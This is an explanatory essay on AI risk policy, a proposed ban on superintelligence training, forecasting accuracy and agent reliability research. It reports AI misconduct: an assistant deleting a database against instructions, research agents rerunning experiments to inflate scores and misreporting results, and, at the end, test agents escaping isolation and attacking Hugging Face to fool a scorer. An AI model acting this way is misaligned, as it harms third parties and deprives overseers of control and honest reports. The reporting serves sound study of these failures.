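Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect experts to agree on how dangerous AI is. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe often differ by orders of magnitude, and there are no similar past events to check them against. They therefore want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever side is right. Governments should also reduce the uncertainty, they argue, by funding research into how criminals actually use AI and requiring companies to report failures. They also favour early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and support for a free press.

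They also recommend some measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. These include publishing models' weights, encouraging competition between developers and having several regulators instead of one. They say governments should pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

Publishing a model's weights fits badly with that advice, because nobody could recall the copies if AI turned out not to be a normal technology.

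Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. They also argue that it creates single points of failure. If thousands of products rely on one company's model, a flaw in that model affects all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s could spread widely because so many machines ran Windows. Similarly, a country that relies on keeping a model's weights secret loses its main protection when someone steals them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

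Narayanan and Kapoor see a role for regulation. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was reportedly the most careful and had the best safety record, while Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, partly because it lost its licence. A regulator that can withdraw a licence gives every company a reason to be careful. Social media turned out worse, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of proving how a recommendation algorithm affected anyone. Some uses of AI will be more like social media than like cars, so they want governments to gather evidence early. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because armies at war accept risks that no hospital would.

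### The call for a prohibition

Later in 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) quote that claim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and ask what governments should do if it is true, or has even a 10 percent chance of being true.

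Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, make the case briefly. Nobody can set a model's connection strengths by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers have tried to stop models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks, but the models still do both. If companies cannot solve these problems, they are unlikely to solve harder ones in a system that people might be unable to correct after a mistake.

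Present failures are good evidence that developers cannot reliably control what training produces, but much weaker evidence that a more capable model would try to disempower people. A model can lie about having finished a task without having a larger goal. But Scher and colleagues' argument does not require certainty. They say many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and they point out that nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

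On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, released the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would do the work safely and keep control of the result, and once the public strongly supported going ahead. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. Early signatories included the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates among them and described the group as the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

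The 2023 letter didn't say what would happen if its six months ran out before anyone had solved the problem. The 2025 statement avoids that difficulty, but its conditions for lifting the ban are vague. It doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how many could disagree. A small minority could keep the ban in place for ever if the standard were read strictly, while the companies' own scientists might be enough to lift it if it were read loosely.

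The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that 64 percent in the same survey wanted superhuman AI either banned or suspended until somebody proved it safe. More than a third of respondents must therefore have supported both, so many people evidently did not see regulation and a pause as alternatives. However, the institute campaigns for a ban, and most respondents had probably not considered what a ban would involve.

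### What the draft agreement would limit

No inspector could enforce the statement as written, because nobody can tell before training whether a model will outperform people at nearly everything. A ban has to apply to something measurable earlier. Scher and colleagues chose the computation used in training, and they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce limits on it.

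| Computation in a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Approval and monitoring, using only approved methods |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |

The prohibition would begin at a tenth of the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and at a hundredth of California's threshold. It would have stopped DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both openly published in 2025, which took roughly 4 and 5 times the permitted computation. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low.

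A limit on computation alone would gradually stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. The table below applies that rate to a model that would take 10^26 operations today. The right-hand column concerns the number of chips an owner may keep without monitoring, which the agreement would set at 16 Nvidia H100s or their equivalent.

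| Years from now | Operations needed for the same model | Unmonitored chips that would give the same protection as 16 today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 0.07 |

After a little over four years, anyone allowed to train up to the limit could build a model that today would take a hundred times that much computation. Officials could lower the limits each year, but within three years they would have to monitor single chips, and eventually ordinary home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, saved as much computation by itself as about two years of typical progress.

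The agreement would therefore also ban research that advances general AI capabilities or makes the rules harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no way to avoid it here. They would exempt specific applications such as self-driving cars.

Doubters who support the research ban because LLMs are unreliable might find that it later covers some of the work they recommend as a replacement. Scher and colleagues worry that an alternative to deep learning might need far less computation, and the coalition could extend the ban to any such method that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. If Marcus is right that AI needs symbolic methods, and somebody makes them work, a limit on computation might not cover them.

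### Finding the chips and checking compliance

Few companies can make the chips that frontier training needs, so the coalition could track new chips from the factory onwards. Existing chips would be harder to find, so Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, data on electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They don't think a voluntary register would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

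Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, but the coalition would try to develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips to do some of the checking.

At the limit of 16 chips, one hidden group is not much of a threat. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps half that in practice, so sixteen of them would pass 10^22 operations in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10^24. A hundred such groups working together without losing speed could reach 10^24 in two weeks. Slow connections between them would make it take longer, but developers have been getting better at training across several sites. The coalition would therefore have to find most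 of the small groups, or at least notice the people coordinating them.

Enforcing the ban on research would depend on monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned work. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar methods, since a new algorithm would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

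If a country broke the rules openly, or never joined, the coalition would begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. All of this assumes the leading countries take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include several years of alignment researchers solving the problems they set themselves, agreement that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble, because an early AI might be too weak to solve the problem and a stronger one might be misaligned.

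They acknowledge that governments do not yet want such an agreement, and propose starting with measures to build confidence between countries. They say the plan would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that delay would weaken it as chips spread and methods changed. A staged approach is politically more realistic, but it may delay the agreement until the plan is no longer sufficient.

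### If one failure cannot be undone

Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm while keeping its essential functions, a definition they take from two scholars of governance. This definition makes sense only if the system survives. Scher and colleagues object that some technologies favour the attacker so strongly that defence isn't feasible, and give biological weapons as a possible example. In other areas, defenders might win eventually but lose at first. For instance, it may be possible to secure all critical software against AI attacks, but AI could become able to attack it before anyone finishes securing it.

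Layers of defence are still worth having, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a misaligned or misused system has to get past four defences to cause a disaster, and each defence stops nine attempts out of ten. If the defences fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. With 100 attempts a year, that means about one disaster a century. A bank would readily accept that rate of successful fraud, but if the disaster is extinction, the same rate means a roughly 10 percent chance of it every ten years.

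If one attempt in 1,000 exploits a flaw that all four defences share, perhaps because they all use the same AI model, a disaster happens about once every nine years. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to relying on a single model, because different models are less likely to have the same flaw. But it also supports Scher and colleagues' narrower point that learning from small failures and repairing defences works only if the small failures come before the irreversible one.

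Much of the disagreement is about whether people could keep correcting AI systems as they become more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor think they could, because people hand over power gradually and take it back when a system misbehaves. Scher and colleagues expect that AI systems doing AI research could produce a far more capable system within months or a few years, and that the hardest alignment problems will appear only in systems people can no longer correct. If so, a good record with earlier systems would be little evidence that the far more capable one was safe.

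### If AI turns out to be ordinary

Scher and colleagues list many of the drawbacks of their own plan. People would go without useful new systems, the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that defenders would lose better tools for finding software flaws, while a determined enemy might build such tools in secret.

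If they are right about adoption, though, a halt on training would forgo fewer benefits in its first years than one might expect. Hospitals and factories would still be learning to use existing models, much as factory owners once spent decades learning to use electric motors. The losses would grow as they finished learning, and would be larger from the start wherever existing models are too unreliable to use. A better sepsis predictor might be permitted as a narrow model, but a general model that produced fewer false drug doses might require training that the agreement forbids.

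Both sides also fear a concentration of power, but from different causes. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI would leave a few companies and governments in control of it. Scher and colleagues think the restrictions create some risk of authoritarian rule, but that a race to superintelligence creates more, because between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology ever built. The risk from a race depends on superintelligence being possible and on somebody being able to control it. If AI is an ordinary technology, the new inspection powers would remain even though the danger used to justify them never existed.

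Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction should persuade any government. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in effect that the 10 percent is a guess and that a state needs a better justification to restrict what people may do. They are right that nobody can calculate the number, but for the same reason nobody can show that the risk is negligible, so a government that does nothing until the number is reliable is also relying on a guess.

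### Whether a training ban needs mass surveillance

In November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that Hendrycks had favoured narrow technical rules but said AI companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. The pause would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and companies could still sell access to their existing models. They would use the time to make those models more reliable and secure, and to help repair critical infrastructure.

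Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, said on the same panel that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

How far he is right depends on what the ban covers. The largest training runs take place in enormous buildings that use as much electricity as a town, and a government can inspect those without searching personal computers. It would need powers over perhaps a few dozen companies. The United States already inspects nuclear facilities and controls exports of sensitive technology, as Scher and colleagues point out, and neither requires it to watch the whole population.

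The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would go much further. A university department or small company with 17 of the listed chips would have to move them into a monitored facility. Thousands of researchers could expect interviews about their work, and intelligence agencies would have a reason to take an interest in them. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting these powers by defining them narrowly, sharing control between countries and publishing how officials use them. These safeguards can help, but intelligence agencies usually work in secret, so it is hard for outsiders to check that they keep to the limits.

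The charge is strongest over the long run. If algorithms keep improving, a ban that begins with a few data centres must eventually extend to ordinary computers or stop working. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument against nonproliferation, and predict "increasingly draconian measures". Scher and colleagues agree about the trend, and doubt that governments could monitor home computers. They also consider such monitoring morally undesirable, which is one of their reasons for stopping research on algorithms early. A permanent ban on training therefore means choosing between close surveillance of some thousands of researchers now and much wider surveillance later.

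A pause of a few years on the largest runs could avoid most of both. At the rate of improvement in the table above, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now would still take more than 10^25 in two years, which requires a large data centre. But such a pause would gain only limited time, and Hendrycks asked for an indefinite one.

### What AI researchers said in the AAAI survey

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of its community with 475 respondents. About two thirds of them worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53 percent were in North America.

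The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 percent of the AI researchers surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Seventy percent opposed halting AGI research until safety mechanisms were in place, and 82 percent thought that any AGI a private company developed should be under public control.

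If the same people answered all three questions, at least 46 percent both doubted that scaling would work and opposed a halt, and at least 58 percent doubted scaling but still wanted public control of a privately built AGI. Many of these researchers, like Marcus, therefore wanted outside control of a technology they did not expect present methods to produce. In the report's chapter on ethics and safety, about 61 percent named regulation as a way to address the problems, though more chose education or technical research.

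The figure for opposition to a halt may combine two opinions. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes the majority as people who either did not support a halt or believed that nobody could enforce one. Someone in the second group might support a halt if inspectors could make it work, and Scher and colleagues were trying to solve that enforcement problem.

Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports the doubters as 76 percent of all 475 respondents, but their real number may be smaller because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If the response rate for the AGI questions was in that range, the 76 percent represents between about 110 and 200 people, who chose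 to answer because the subject interested them. AAAI warns about this self-selection bias in its chapter on AI with a physical body.

The question about scaling was also fairly narrow. LeCun could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a different kind of deep learning to reach human-level intelligence. Someone who thought one more good idea would be enough could give the same answer. The answers predate the systems of late 2025 and 2026, which may have changed some respondents' views. The question about a halt covered all research aimed at AGI, so a respondent could oppose a halt and still accept a limit on the largest training runs.

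## 2025 to mid-2026: more capable systems that still fail unpredictably

The AAAI report came out in March 2025. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had done things that many specialists had expected to take decades, but people still had to check much of the systems' ordinary work. The successes are strong evidence against some of the doubters' predictions, though the need for checking supports their separate claim that the systems are unreliable.

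### What AI systems learned to do

In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054, as Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Models' scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent in September 2026. That month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the benchmark's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

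For software, the best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon. METR, which evaluates AI models, explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them much faster than a person.

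According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), the horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

The latest time horizon estimates are imprecise. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the statistical range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and the model could already do most of them. The trend is more certain than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make any single horizon 2.3 times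 too long or too short.

A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do 12 hours of a professional's normal work. METR's tasks are self-contained, a computer can mark them, and the human times come from people new to the project. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues included longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models again did worse where the work needed judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when they designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

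### Who expected too little

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Some of them, including his own, look like this:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
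| METR horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Most people made lower benchmark forecasts than Todd and missed by more. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who assumed that advances they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low mainly because he expected progress, which had sped up in 2024, to slow partway back to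 the older trend.

Some forecasts were close, though, so "almost everyone" is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a different survey, whose median respondent expected 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. The result was 40.7 percent. The survey was also fairly close on two other benchmarks, but it was 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark.

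Most forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and sales but were right that it would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. Benchmarks therefore do not show how fast AI is changing hospitals or factories.

### The doubters' record

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but was proved wrong within about 15 months. Other claims by doubters are harder to judge.

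| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not soon solve major open problems in mathematics (Marcus) | It had solved hundreds by October 2026, and OpenAI had announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem | Failed |
| Deep learning needs enormous amounts of data to learn something (Marcus) | Three new models learned a board game substantially better over ten plays | Weakened |
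| Scaling up LLMs or current methods will not produce human-level intelligence (LeCun, most AAAI respondents) | Large gains, but developers changed the methods as well as the scale | Open |
| AI will change the economy over decades (Narayanan and Kapoor) | No large effect on GDP or employment yet | Holds so far |
| AI will not do much better than trained people at geopolitical forecasting or persuasion (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Neither mathematics nor coding scores test this | Open |
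| LLMs are unreliable and nobody knows how to fix it (Marcus) | Some kinds of reliability have improved and others barely have | Partly holds |

The board-game result comes from Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve much with practice at this game. Ten plays are very little data, but the models had already trained on vast amounts of text, and the result covers only one game.

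The claim about scaling is hard to settle because nobody tested scale alone. Progress came from larger training runs together with reinforcement learning, extra computation when answering, and software that lets a model use tools. LeCun can argue that these additions show scale was not enough. Marcus might add that reinforcement learning worked best in mathematics and coding, where a program with explicit rules can check each answer, and that such a program is the kind of symbolic component he always wanted. Both defences are fair up to a point, but if any added component counts in the doubters' favour, no achievement could count against them.

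### Measuring reliability separately

A model can solve a math problem that had been open for decades and still give a customer the wrong refund. Failures in ordinary use were fairly common by 2025. For example, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without asking the user to confirm.

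Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, a Princeton group that includes Arvind Narayanan, cite both cases in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They follow aviation and nuclear engineering in treating reliability as several properties. An agent is consistent if it gets the same result each time it does the same task. It is robust if small changes, such as a reworded request, don't disrupt its performance. It is predictable if its confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong. It is safe, in a narrow sense, if its mistakes do little damage.

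They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. One, GAIA, has 165 research tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The group also reworded each task in five ways, made a fifth of tool calls fail, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the group asked the agent how confident it was.

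The consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Suppose an airline's agent handles the same valid refund request five times. It scores 1 if it approves the refund every time, 0.36 if it approves four times, and 0.04 if it approves three times. An agent that wrongly refuses all five times also scores 1, because the score measures repeatability, not accuracy. Repeatability matters because a company can find the requests an agent always gets wrong and send them to a person. It can't do that if the agent fails on different requests each day.

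Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on GAIA. Consistency stayed low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed. Many did worse when the request was reworded, which is odd because a broken tool would cause a person more trouble.

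Newer models, especially Anthropic's, were much better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence more closely matched how often they were right. A model that reports 80 percent confidence on every task can still be perfectly calibrated if it gets 80 percent of them right, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong. Models' ability to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones improved on customer service tasks but not on the GAIA benchmark, where some of the newest models were worse. A hospital that wants doctors to check only the doubtful answers depends on this ability.

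The newest models also broke the airline's rules much less often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and severe ones were rare.

The group designed its reliability scores to leave out accuracy as far as possible, so a small improvement in them is compatible with a large drop in failures. A 2026 model fails much less often than a 2024 model, but its remaining failures are nearly as hard to anticipate. The study covers only two kinds of task, with one software setup for each, and relies on another AI model to judge safety. The newest systems it tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and several stronger models have since come out. The findings also suit the view of AI that Kapoor and Narayanan already held.

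### Research write-ups that overstated the results

Users can repair much of the damage from an AI system's failures if the system reports them honestly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that models did not always do so when the research group Epoch AI asked them to do AI research. Researchers had recently invented a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had never seen the paper on this method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It gave each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and asked them to invent a method that beat a strong existing one.

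Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. It also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch accounted for the slowdown. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that scored well by chance. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Both reports also presented existing ideas as largely new. A person would therefore have had to check everything, which removes part of the benefit of using AI for research.

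Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, based its method on the published one without saying so.

Epoch also tested models on its own office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models by the standards they apply to staff. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65 percent of those standards, and Epoch would have sent every piece of work back for revision. In one experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the next versions did not meet the standard either.

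*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, reported a similar result from a different kind of test. Agents spent six days on the main question of each of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

All these tests are small, and Epoch's invention test involved only one invention. They are still better evidence about research than a coding benchmark, because people who knew the subject examined the whole piece of work.

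### What small errors do over many steps

An agent that rarely errs on a single step can still be likely to fail a long task. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*.

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
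| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37 percent of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent, and when they cluster, the agent can finish many more of its tasks. Suppose it misunderstands one task in every hundred, makes all its mistakes there, and gets every step of the other 99 right. It is still right on about 99 percent of steps, but it now finishes 99 percent of its tasks. METR found some clustering of this kind. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

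The same clustering makes repeated attempts less useful. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success and somebody could recognise a correct answer, five attempts would produce one 97 percent of the time. With METR's pattern, and assuming a 50 percent chance per attempt on the tasks with mixed results, five attempts would succeed only about 66 percent of the time, because retrying does not help with tasks that the agent always fails.

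Checking each step helps more. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the agent corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. If the checker is a copy of the same model and misses half the errors because it makes the same mistakes, the chance rises only to about 61 percent.

Checks also raise false alarms. If this one flags 5 percent of the correct steps, a person supervising a 100-step task will see about five false alarms and at most one real one. She may soon stop looking, like the bank employee who has to approve every payment. Checks that take little effort and are nearly certain, such as running a program to see whether it works, are therefore more useful, but they are available mainly in the fields where AI has already improved most.

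### Whether capability brings reliability

People who believe in rapid progress can reply that AI systems are unreliable only because their capabilities are still growing. The table on steps supports this. To succeed half the time, an agent must get about 99.3 percent of steps right on a 100-step task and about 99.93 percent on a 1,000-step task. METR's 50 percent horizon grew 180-fold, from 4 minutes in 2023 to 12 hours in 2026. If longer tasks have proportionally more steps and errors are independent, the rate of uncorrected errors must have fallen by a factor of about 180.

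Horizons at higher success rates have also grown quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success but only 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Todd reports that the 80 percent horizon reached 3 hours in April 2026, about seven times as long as eight months earlier. The comparison is approximate because METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements, but the new tasks can't easily explain such a large increase. METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend. As a small example, Epoch staff now partly automate simple charts because Fable 5.1 became good enough at making them.

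None of this shows that agents are dependable today. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. Extending a curve of METR's type through GPT-5's two figures would put its 99 percent horizon at about 30 seconds. That estimate could be well off, because Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so the simple curve fits badly in that range. Still, a bank can't rely on an agent that completes half-hour jobs only 80 percent of the time.

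Benchmark gains may also overstate how much AI has improved at real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate system would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks and that people keep giving better agents harder work. Their data support the view that more capable agents are more reliable on calibration and rule-breaking, but count against it on consistency. Reliability therefore improves unevenly with capability, and a company can't infer how much it has improved from a mathematics score.

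### Rare faults in wide use

Suppose Heron makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 tasks. If people use it for ten million tasks a day, it makes 100 such mistakes a day, or 36,500 a year. If Northfield cut the mistake rate to a tenth with a better model but use grew tenfold, there would still be 100 a day.

Few of Heron's users would notice. A hospital that gives it 200 tasks a day would see a serious mistake about once in 500 days, and its doctors would have good reason to trust Heron in the meantime. Only someone who collects reports from thousands of hospitals would see the pattern. The errors might also happen together. If a faulty update caused 10,000 mistakes on one day in every hundred, the average would be the same, but the mistakes could overwhelm the people who correct them.

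Testing before release would probably miss a fault this rare. To be 95 percent confident that Heron's failure rate is below one in 100,000, Northfield would need about 300,000 test tasks with no failures, and the tests would have to resemble real use. The Princeton study made 955 plain runs of each model, five per task. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but they don't have to prove this by testing alone because, as Marcus pointed out in 2018, designers use parts whose performance is already known.

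The reliability an AI system needs depends on how its output is used. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial into real use, with stricter minimums where nobody reviews the agent's actions. A programmer can work with an assistant that is wrong a tenth of the time, because she reads the code before she uses it. The same error rate would be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds overnight without review. A demand like Marcus's in 2026, to pause development until AI is reliable, would need to specify the task, the acceptable failure rate and probably who checks the output.

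Better reliability scores would not remove the danger of a system that pursues the wrong goal. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while doing something its users never wanted, and greater reliability would make such an agent more effective.

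## Summer 2026: incidents that happened before release

An agent that pursues something its users never wanted does more damage if it is persistent and skilled. In July 2026, agents of this kind attacked real companies and people during two cybersecurity tests, one run by OpenAI and the other by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

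OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used weaker safeguards than those in its products so it could see what the models could do. It had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. Most of the later attack came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

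The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks kept looking for another way to pass. They found a way to leave messages for one another, and then a way onto the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

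The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject flags obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they obtained the flags, so the attack could not have improved their results.

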